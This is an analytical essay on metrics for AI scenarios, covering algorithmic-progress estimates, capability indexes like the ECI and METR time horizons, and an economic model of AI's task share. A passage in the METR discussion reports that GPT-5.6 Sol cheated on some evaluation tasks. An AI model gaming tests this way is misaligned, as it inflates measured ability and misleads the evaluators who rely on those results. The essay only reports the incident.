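The eight-month estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on one or more of three standard tests of prediction error, along with each model's size, amount of training data and publication date.

They started with a scaling law based on parameters, N, and data, D, and replaced both with "effective" quantities that also grow with the date:

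N_eff = N × exp(g_N × years)

D_eff = D × exp(g_D × years)

The constants g_N and g_D are the yearly rates at which algorithms improve in their use of parameters (N) and data (D). Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, A grows at a rate of g_N + g_D. The best estimate was that A doubled every 8.4 months, or grew 2.7-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the doubling time.

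This kind of growth, if it held from 2014 to 2023, would make algorithms about 22,000 times as efficient. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute would have grown about 22-billion-fold. Ho and colleagues are wary of this extrapolation because they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain between any two models in their data.

In their main equation, A depends only on the date. They also tried versions in which the benefit of adding parameters and training data changed over time, and these fit the historical record nearly as well. That record therefore can't show whether an algorithm's advantage is the same for small and large training runs.

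Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency also varies widely among models from the same period, so a single value of A for 2026 would be only an average.

### Gains that grow with the training run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the effect of scale directly by training small models with old and new methods. The most important comparison was between the LSTM, a standard design for language models before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

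They then extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP. Relative to an LSTM, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold:

- The switch to the Transformer contributed 352-fold.
- A better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7-fold.
- All the improvements that help equally at every scale contributed 2.6-fold.

The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. Developers using a lot of compute therefore gained far more from the same inventions than developers using little.

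This is a problem for the formula because changing C also changes A. Suppose researchers in both More Chips and Better Algorithms discover the same new architecture, and its advantage grows with compute as the Transformer's did. Gundlach and colleagues find that the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew about 63% a year while compute grew 4.1-fold a year, which means that A was roughly proportional to C^0.35. Growth in compute alone then increases the new architecture's advantage 4.3-fold in More Chips (64^0.35) and 2.1-fold in Better Algorithms (8^0.35). A therefore differs by a factor of two between the two futures, even though their researchers know the same things.

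Another problem is that measured progress depends on the reference algorithm. Many recent Transformers use a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the model for each token and roughly halves the compute needed at every scale. As these models grow, their advantage over an LSTM increases 63% a year. Their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2, so progress measured against it is zero. Radiative forcing also needs a reference year, but switching from 1750 to another year only means subtracting a constant, whereas switching the reference for A requires knowing how much compute each model used.

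None of this invalidates a short-term forecast in which compute and algorithms keep growing together as they did in the past. The problem arises when a scenario separates them, and scenarios exist partly to explore that kind of change. A future like Better Algorithms may also not be reachable, because a society short of chips could also be short of new algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest algorithmic advances have needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with experiments using the rest.

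### Replies and newer estimates

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho revisits his earlier estimate and takes the evidence on scale seriously, with reservations. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying them to runs of 10²³ FLOP means extrapolating across more than five orders of magnitude. Scale also can't easily explain why AI improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is the likelier explanation.

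Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined training methods from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for larger models, which can absorb more text of mixed quality. If so, data's part of A shrinks as C grows, while the Transformer's part increases.

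Their results also raise doubts about additivity. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, but the joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year comes to only 15-fold over six years. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, the total gain was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. In both experiments, multiplication overstated the total by a factor of almost three.

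Other recent estimates of A cover a wide range. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach measures progress with data and model size held fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling price of running openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a given score.

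| Source | What the estimate measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models' scores on fairly easy tests | 1.57× |
| Gundlach | Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6× |
| Ho and colleagues | Error in predicting text, main training only | 2.7× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Compute needed to run a model at a fixed score | 3× |
| Epoch AI | All training, as a best guess | 10× |
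| MIRI | Least training compute to reach a fixed score | 60× |

Several published rates of algorithmic progress are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this similarity is a coincidence, because some of the rates are for training a model and others are for running it.

Ho's 80% range for the best guess is 2- to 50-fold a year, or 8- to 125,000-fold over three years. Combined with 64 times the compute, this implies that effective compute grows between 512-fold and 8 million-fold. Two teams could therefore agree on every fact about chips and training runs and still put the same scenario in very different rows. By comparison, the upper end of the IPCC's range for human-caused forcing in 2019 is less than twice the lower end.

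### Gains after the main training

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues excludes everything after a model's main training. Reasoning models get much of their ability from that later stage. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly 10-fold gain on tests of science and mathematics, which would make them about as large an improvement as the Transformer on some tests. Such gains depend heavily on the task, since reinforcement learning works best on problems with checkable answers. A model might therefore have a much higher value of A for mathematics than for managing a project.

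Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which affect the economy. Better algorithms could then speed up AI research more than other work. An economist would need a measure of effective compute for broad capabilities, while a forecaster of AI research would need one for narrow capabilities.

Distillation causes a different problem. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it imitated, with about 3% of the training compute. This suggests an A above 30. But if the largest existing model used 10²⁵ FLOP, distilling it into another model with 10²⁵ FLOP would not produce the equivalent of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because there is no larger model to imitate. Epoch AI concedes that the usual definition partly breaks down here. The formula allows any C to be multiplied by any A,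 but distillation mainly reduces the compute needed to match what another model can already do.

Compute used while answering also affects the result. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a developer can cut the compute needed per answer by a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much compute in training. Conversely, a model that uses 10 times as much compute per answer might match one with 10 to 100 times its training compute. The same model could therefore have values of E up to 100 times apart, depending on how long its user lets it work. To compare scenarios, authors would have to agree on a fixed amount of compute per answer, but an amount that suits a chatbot would be too small for an agent that works for days.

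### Does "compute-equivalent gain" rescue the idea?

Adjusting compute for better algorithms solves part of the problem, because it can put gains from before, during and after training in the same unit, the compute-equivalent gain. An improvement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit without it. The improvement can be anything that raises a model's score, including a new architecture, a better prompt or more running time before the model answers.

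Gundlach and colleagues also make the gain a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. A new method then needs only C / f(C) to match the old method's result at compute C. This correctly accounts for the gain's dependence on scale, but a modeler can no longer look up a single factor for each year.

One could go further and hold constant the three things that have caused trouble so far: the reference algorithm, the test and the compute allowed per answer. The effective compute of any AI system would then be the training compute that the reference algorithm would need to get the same score. This number would rank all systems consistently, even if some improvements help more at large scale, because the reference algorithm would always need more training compute to get a higher score.

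Compute adjusted for better algorithms would still be hard to measure for the most advanced systems. Nobody has trained an LSTM with 10²³ FLOP, so its score at that level is an extrapolation. For some tasks, the reference algorithm might never match a modern system, however much compute it had, and the modern system's equivalent compute would be infinite. If the reference algorithm's scores improve very slowly at large scale, a small error in measuring a score leads to a huge error in the FLOP estimate.

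The number would also no longer describe an input. A power company or chip maker could not use it to estimate demand, because it refers to a training run that nobody carried out. All its information about ability would come from the test score, so a scenario author could use the score directly.

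## Could a capability index serve as the common metric?

A score on a single test would make a poor common metric, because most tests can distinguish between AI systems for only a few years. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, excludes every question that a leading model could already answer when the test was made. When it appeared in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Google's Gemini 3 has since reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

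A capability index gets around this by combining easy and hard tests into one score. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

### Fitting models and tests together

Few models have taken all the same tests, so the index relies on models that have taken more than one. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates an American mathematics competition. Those two scores help show how much harder the second test is. With enough overlaps like this one, the index can place a weak model that took only the first test on the same scale as a strong model that took only the second.

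The index assumes that every model has one ability and that every test has a difficulty and a slope, a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The test's slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

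For example, suppose OTIS Mock AIME has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, and FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test, has a difficulty of 157 and a slope of 0.15. These are round numbers chosen to fit a few of Epoch AI's published scores, not Epoch AI's own estimates. GPT-5 has an ability of 150, so its expected score on OTIS Mock AIME is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × 10)), or 88%. It actually scored 87%.

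| Model | Ability (ECI) | OTIS Mock AIME, predicted | Actual | FrontierMath, predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 12% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with extended thinking | 140.6 | 53% | 69% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 88% | 87% | 26% | 25% |

The formula can also estimate a new model's ability from its test scores. A model that scored 40% on FrontierMath would have an estimated ability of about 154, and its results on other tests would then raise or lower that estimate.

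### A scale with no zero of its own

Only the difference between ability and difficulty enters the formula, so the predictions would stay the same if Epoch added 1,000 to every ability and difficulty. They would also stay the same if it multiplied every ability and difficulty by ten and divided every slope by ten. The data therefore can't determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is, so someone has to choose both.

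Ho and colleagues set the original scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI rescaled it for the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Percentage differences between scores are meaningless because the zero point is arbitrary. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the public scale but 46% higher on the original one (2.65 against 1.81). By contrast, a forcing of 4 W/m² is twice a forcing of 2 W/m² in any unit of energy. The watt is also defined independently of climate scenarios, while an ECI point is defined only by the tests and models used to build the index.

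Differences between scores are more meaningful. Epoch says that a gain of 10 points should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But this depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A differently shaped curve could fit the same data and rank the AI models in the same order while spacing them differently. The ranking alone would be enough to order the rows of a matrix, but a model that has to calculate the effect of an extra 10 points would also need the spacing to be right.

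### Difficulty measured with a stopwatch

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit. It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, with people timed on tasks that ranged from seconds to many hours. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes:

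chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)))

This formula is nearly the same as the ECI's, except that it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.7. A 30-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, so the model should succeed 80% of the time. On an eight-hour task, two doublings above the horizon, it should succeed 20% of the time.

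A two-hour horizon measures how much human labor the AI can replace at a given success rate, not how long the AI works alone. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

The UK Government Office for Science reports a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This 180-fold increase amounts to 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or roughly one every three months. METR (2026) similarly estimates a doubling every 89 days since 2024.

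The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she thought this far too conservative, though she didn't take the exact figure for Opus 4.6 literally. METR's David Rein has also stressed how noisy the measurement is, according to Understanding AI.

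The noise comes mainly from a shortage of long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

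In November 2026, METR added tasks to the collection that were more open-ended or were estimated to take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One new task was to design a test that METR's own researchers would find useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that no AI-designed test met that standard. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

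A horizon also applies to only one kind of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, one of its main authors at METR (2026) says horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. The author puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

### Is there one ability to measure?

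An index has a big advantage over compute, even compute adjusted for algorithms, because it counts every source of improvement. Reinforcement learning, distillation and longer thinking all show up in test scores, and nobody has to convert each into FLOP. A rich country with many chips and a poorer one with better algorithms can reach the same score, so an index meets the condition that many routes can lead to the same value.

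Sufficiency is harder to meet. It requires models with the same score to do equally well at everything else, so that the score can stand in for the model. The evidence for this is fairly good across long periods. Ho and colleagues found that the index accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on tests with more than 40 recorded scores, and 71% on tests with more than 25. These figures are somewhat inflated because they were calculated on the same scores used to fit the index. The index also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single tests.

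Another way to look for a single ability is principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions that best reproduce a table of scores. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Burnham in which two dimensions explained most of the variation. The first roughly matched the index. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Anthropic's models. Claude models also did better than the index predicted on a test of software repair and worse on a test of images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

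A strong first dimension doesn't prove that models have one general ability, though. From 2023 to 2025, developers increased compute, improved their data and refined their training, so scores on almost every test rose together. Any data covering that period would produce a strong first dimension, even if coding and vision depended on separate skills. Comparing models of similar overall ability is a better check, and at the frontier their scores on the same test often differ. In Epoch AI's data, o3 and GPT-5 mini, both on their "high" settings, have ECIs of 144.3 and 144.1, but o3 solved 10% of FrontierMath and GPT-5 mini solved 20%.

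A scenario writer can't assume that AI abilities will keep rising together. Developers might invest heavily in software agents and neglect robots, or the reverse. The same problem arose with effective compute when a scenario separated compute from algorithms.

### Right once or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer easy questions consistently, which an average score can't show. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

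These five models got at least one answer right in every family, so they could do the tasks but sometimes failed. Weaker models were much less consistent, and one had a gap of 80 percentage points between occasional and consistent success. Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text.

Models fail less often on easy tasks in general than on this exam, because Kelly and colleagues started with failures people had shared on social media and kept a question only if at least one model in a trial group got it wrong. But two models with the same average can be useful for quite different things, and that matters more than the size of the drop.

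Suppose one model always fails the same 3% of tasks and never fails the rest, while another has a 3% chance of failing any task. Both score 97%. Once a company has learned which tasks the first model fails, it can leave that model unsupervised on everything else. The second model would finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰), if its errors are independent. An economist would predict far more automation from the first model, even though a capability index would rate the two the same.

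METR's measure is also hard to apply at high success rates. METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons, but they come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% figure is not fully independent evidence. METR says in a note that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, nearly all free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

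### Nine numbers instead of one

If a single number hides too much, a scenario could use a profile of several ratings. Hobbs and colleagues graded their four trajectories with the OECD's AI capability indicators, which rate AI from 1 to 5 in nine areas: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. Level 5 corresponds to human ability. Someone modeling warehouses could use the ratings for handling objects and robotic intelligence, and someone modeling call centers could use those for language and social interaction.

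A profile describes AI better than a single index does, but it is much harder to use as an axis. Nine indicators with five levels each allow 5⁹, or 1,953,125, profiles, and combining these with five societies would give almost 10 million cells. Most profiles would never occur, since several abilities tend to improve together, but the rest would still lack a clear order. One profile ranks above another only if it is at least as good on all nine indicators, which is true for about 2% of randomly chosen pairs.

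The organizers of a matrix could choose a few standard profiles, much as climate researchers chose four RCPs from hundreds of published scenarios. Four profiles and five societies would make a manageable 20 cells. But the RCPs also differed in their mixtures of gases, and researchers could use forcing to judge whether results for one mixture would be valid for another. Profiles have no equivalent measure, so nobody could say how far results for an AI that is strong in language and weak in robotics apply to one that is slightly weaker in language and much stronger in robotics.

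If the standard profiles rose together in all nine areas, they would be easy to order, but a single number would work just as well. A reasonable compromise would be one ordered series of profiles plus one or two important exceptions, like the variants that Hobbs and colleagues gave their trajectories.

Another compromise is to publish separate indexes for particular fields alongside a general one, as Epoch AI does for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 can perform in mathematics like one with a score of 160. A security analyst would probably prefer the cybersecurity index, which includes tests that the general index leaves out. An economist studying nursing or sales has no equivalent index to use.

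### A ruler that changes length

Epoch AI recalculates all its scores together whenever it adds models or tests, so a model's score can change without any change in the model. For example, o3 on its high setting had an ECI of 144.3 in one version of the data and 146.8 in a later one. At the index's launch, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so this 2.5-point revision was equivalent to about half a doubling. Individual scores are also uncertain by a similar amount. In the later version, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, with a range of 146.6 to 152.6.

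METR's figures have changed more. When it enlarged its task collection in January 2026, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to that of the GPT-4 version with the larger drop therefore grew 3.6-fold, even though METR kept many of the old tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

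Statistical choices also affect the measured horizons. Correcting one setting in the curve fitting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to 4o4 AI's summary of a technical note. In the note itself, METR (2026) describes the choice of tasks as a more familiar source of error. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and the topics that happen to be common at a given length can shift the result, often by a factor of two in either direction.

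Climate researchers also revise their numbers, as the IPCC did with the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. But they still measured forcing in watts per square metre, so anyone could convert old results into new ones. A revision of the ECI changes the scale itself. If a 2026 scenario uses an ECI of 170, readers in 2030 will need to know which edition of the index it refers to.

The composition of the index is partly arbitrary too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one test into two similar halves would double its weight without any change in the models. Companies can also build their own versions. According to *Epoch AI*, a short online profile, Anthropic extended the index with hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

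One remedy is to freeze an edition of the index, as economists do when they state prices in the dollars of a particular year. A frozen index would work until its hardest tests became too easy. Near the top of a test, tiny differences in scores imply large differences in ability. With the slope of 0.2 from the earlier example, going from 50% to 51% is a gain of 0.2 points, while going from 98% to 99% is a gain of 3.5. A single mistake in the answer key can then change a model's index value by more than a year's work by a small developer would. Sarma and colleagues estimate that leading tests often saturate within two years.

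The hard end of the scale is unreliable for a different reason. Most models score close to zero on a new test, so their scores are little help in estimating its difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. The index is therefore most accurate for models in the middle of its range, but scenarios are mostly about models above that range.

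### Training toward the score

Developers can also raise a score without making their models more useful by the same amount. Test questions leak into training data, and companies train their models on similar problems. This is hard to prevent because, as METR's January note explains, any task that a computer can grade can be used for reinforcement learning. To avoid overstating the models' abilities, METR would need more realistic tasks than the AI companies use for training, but the companies have far more money.

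*How to game the METR plot* makes a similar point about the range of task lengths that then largely determined the leading models' horizons. The collection had only 14 tasks in that range, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning, so one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. A developer could get them by buying training exercises in those fields. The article doesn't accuse anyone of doing this to look better on METR's chart, but companies have commercial reasons to train on such tasks, which is enough to make the chart a poor guide to other kinds of work.

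The bias can also differ between groups of models. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train more aggressively for tests, so the index may understate how far these models lag behind the best proprietary ones. That lag accounts for much of the difference in security between two of the British scenarios, so measuring it wrongly could put a scenario in the wrong place.

Companies can influence an AI capability index, but a government can't change radiative forcing by misreporting its emissions. Companies would have more reason to influence the index if it became the official label for scenarios, and perhaps for laws built on them. Epoch protects its index to some degree by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, where a developer can't choose which results to publish.

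### From a score to wages or cyberattacks

An index needs models that calculate the score from inputs and models that calculate effects from the score. The first kind exists in rough form. Ho and colleagues estimated how the index rises with training compute within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, where the training method stayed the same. On average, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units on their scale, or 9 ECI points, and the increase for individual families ranged from about 7 to 11 points.

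They also suggest using the index to detect when AI progress speeds up. In simulations, their method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also reported a speedup in 38% of the simulations that had none. In the historical data, they found that progress was nearly twice as fast after April 2024. The method could help planners judge which trajectory the world is following, as long as they don't act on the first sign of a speedup.

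The link from the score to AI's effects is much weaker. A forecasting model by the AI Futures Project uses time horizons as an input to estimate when AI will be able to automate coding. In its note, METR points out that changing a single assumption, about how quickly the doublings speed up, can move the estimate from 2028 to 2050. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. Even if an AI needs help half as often, its remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

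Workplace results suggest the conversion will be difficult. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the ECI.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from the ECI with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap comes from comparing tidy test problems with messy research, which the ECI is not meant to measure. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so a correction made this year would be wrong next year. A constant gap would be easy to correct, as climate researchers can multiply a forcing by its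 efficacy.

Like the British capability score, the index also ignores what a model costs to run, and it ignores speed as well.

### Could a scenario for 2035 use today's scale?

An index is a reasonable way to state a technical trajectory for the next two or three years. Ho and colleagues found that the most capable models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They calculated that if this continued, the time horizon would be about 17 weeks in October 2028. Modelers who disagreed with that forecast would still know roughly what it described.

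Over ten years, the index could give very different scores to two scenarios that no existing test could tell apart. A gain of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, that trend leads to an ECI of about 281 in 2035. At half the speed, the score would be about 215. With the difficulty and slope assumed earlier for FrontierMath, the slower AI would already solve 99.98% of FrontierMath's problems, and the faster one would get fewer than one in 100 million wrong.

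Converting the scores into time horizons doesn't help. At 5 points per doubling, the slower trend gives a horizon of about nine years of full-time human work, and the faster one about 77,000 years. The second figure has no clear meaning, because METR can't time a person on such a task, and a project of that size would need thousands of people working together. Even a three-year horizon is ambiguous, according to METR's note. It could describe an AI that works for three years with the usual feedback from a manager, or one that does the whole job alone, and METR's collection has no tasks that would distinguish between the two.

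Epoch could extend the scale by adding harder tests as the old ones become too easy. If each test lasts about two years, it would have to replace the hardest ones four or five times before 2035. Each replacement depends on models that took both the old and new tests, and its errors carry over to the next. If each step added an independent error of 3 points, the combined error after five steps would be almost 7 points, equivalent to more than a doubling of the time horizon. The more serious problem is that the new tests might measure something else. The tests of 2035 may involve running a company or a laboratory, and their scores could be linked to scores on today's mathematics problems without measuring the same ability.

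Physicists know how much energy a forcing of 8.5 W/m² represents and can put it into a climate model, even though nobody has lived in a world with that much forcing. "ECI 281" has no such meaning, because it lies outside the range of existing models and tests. An author writing about 2035 can use an index for the early years of a trajectory, but has to describe the later years by what AI does, either in words or as an amount of work.

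## Could the share of work done by AI serve as the common metric?

Economists usually measure work by counting tasks. They treat each job as a bundle of tasks, weight each task by what employers pay for it, and calculate AI's share of the total. A share of 30% would be meaningful even for an AI far too capable for today's tests to measure, and economists can work out what it implies for wages and employment.

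The share of work done by AI depends on which tasks are automatable, meaning that AI could do them, and which of those are automated, meaning that AI actually does them. A hospital may have software that can write discharge instructions and still ask its nurses to write them. In a scenario matrix, what AI could do belongs in the rows, and what people use it for belongs in the columns because it depends on managers, regulators, customers and unions.

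### Seven inputs

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's research institute, calculates what AI might do to the US economy by 2030. It distinguishes a task, such as reviewing contracts, from its instances, the individual contracts. AI might be able to review contracts while law firms use it for only two in five of them.

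The model has two groups of occupations. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62% of workers, and only their tasks are exposed to AI. Seven inputs define a scenario. The last column of the table sorts these inputs for use in a matrix. Korinek and colleagues do not sort them this way.

| Input, with its value in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Technology or society? |
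|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks within AI's reach (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% | Technology |
| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% | Society |
| Productivity gain on each instance, in logs (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Mostly technology |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% | Both |
| New human tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Both |
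| Effectiveness of job searches in the other group of occupations (μ) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Society |
| Share of missing staff that growing occupations advertise for each month | 10% | 25% | 50% | Society |

AI performs m × d of the economy's tasks, which is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%, in the substantial scenario. A gain of 0.45 in logs means that each of these instances becomes 57% more productive. Since labor earns about 60% of national income, productivity across the economy rises by roughly

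0.6 × m × d × a = 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 3.2%

Higher returns then attract investment. The capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would have been without AI, and GDP 8.3% larger.

Displacement follows a different formula. Machines take over ψ × m × d of the work, and new human tasks replace a fraction ρ of that. The net loss to labor is

(1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d = 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.12 = 6.8%

of the tasks people used to do. Some cognitive workers therefore have to find jobs elsewhere, for example as electricians or nurses. An hour they spend looking outside their own group counts for only 8% of an hour spent inside it, so many of them stay unemployed for a while. Cognitive wages also fall too slowly to keep everyone in their old jobs.

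| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks performed by AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
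| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because they receive 45% of an economy that is 32% larger, which is about 60% of the economy without AI. Owners of capital receive nearly the whole gain. Wages outside cognitive occupations rise by a third, which roughly offsets what cognitive workers lose.

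Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They offer the model as a way to compare people's expectations, and tried this with a survey of 10,980 American adults. They translated each complete set of answers into the model's inputs and calculated the economy it implied. For the middle half of these respondents, the calculated GDP in 2030 was between 3% and 19% higher than without AI. Turning vague expectations about AI into comparable numbers is much of the purpose of a common metric.

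### Three scenarios on a diagonal

The model's reach and adoption inputs, m and d, always enter as a product. Combining the three values of each gives nine possible shares of work done by AI:

| | 20% adoption | 40% adoption | 60% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20% of tasks within reach** | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| **30% of tasks within reach** | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| **50% of tasks within reach** | 10% | 20% | 30% |

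The modest, substantial and extreme scenarios lie on the diagonal, at 4%, 12% and 30%. Technology and adoption advance together across them, so the three scenarios can't show how much of the difference comes from each.

Two cells contain 12%. In one, AI can do 30% of the economy's tasks and people use it fairly often. In the other, AI can do only 20%, but people use it for most of what it can do. With the other inputs equal, the model gives both the same GDP and unemployment. Sarma and colleagues describe economic skeptics who may expect AGI soon but think its effects will take decades. These skeptics could set m at 60% and d at 7%, which gives the same 4% as the modest scenario, although that scenario was written with a much weaker AI in mind.

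Even the input for AI's reach depends partly on how people use AI. Its starting value for mid-2026, 14%, comes from records of the work people do with Claude, so a task that AI could do but that hardly anyone gives to Claude counts as out of reach. The values for 2030 come instead from ratings, published in 2024, of which tasks AI could feasibly affect. Part of the rise from 14% to 30% may therefore reflect the change in how reach is measured.

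### Is 12% always the same 12%?

Two economies in which AI does the same share of the work can have very different wages and unemployment. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.7% higher than without AI if the supply of capital responds as Korinek and colleagues expect. It ends up 9.2% lower if capital is much harder to expand, and 30.1% higher if capital is available without limit at the usual return. The outcome also depends on how quickly wages adjust. With fully flexible wages, cognitive workers' pay drops by 42% and hardly any of them lose their jobs for long. With very rigid wages, their pay rises slightly and 24% of them are unemployed.

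These differences don't count against the metric, because capital markets and wage setting belong in the columns.

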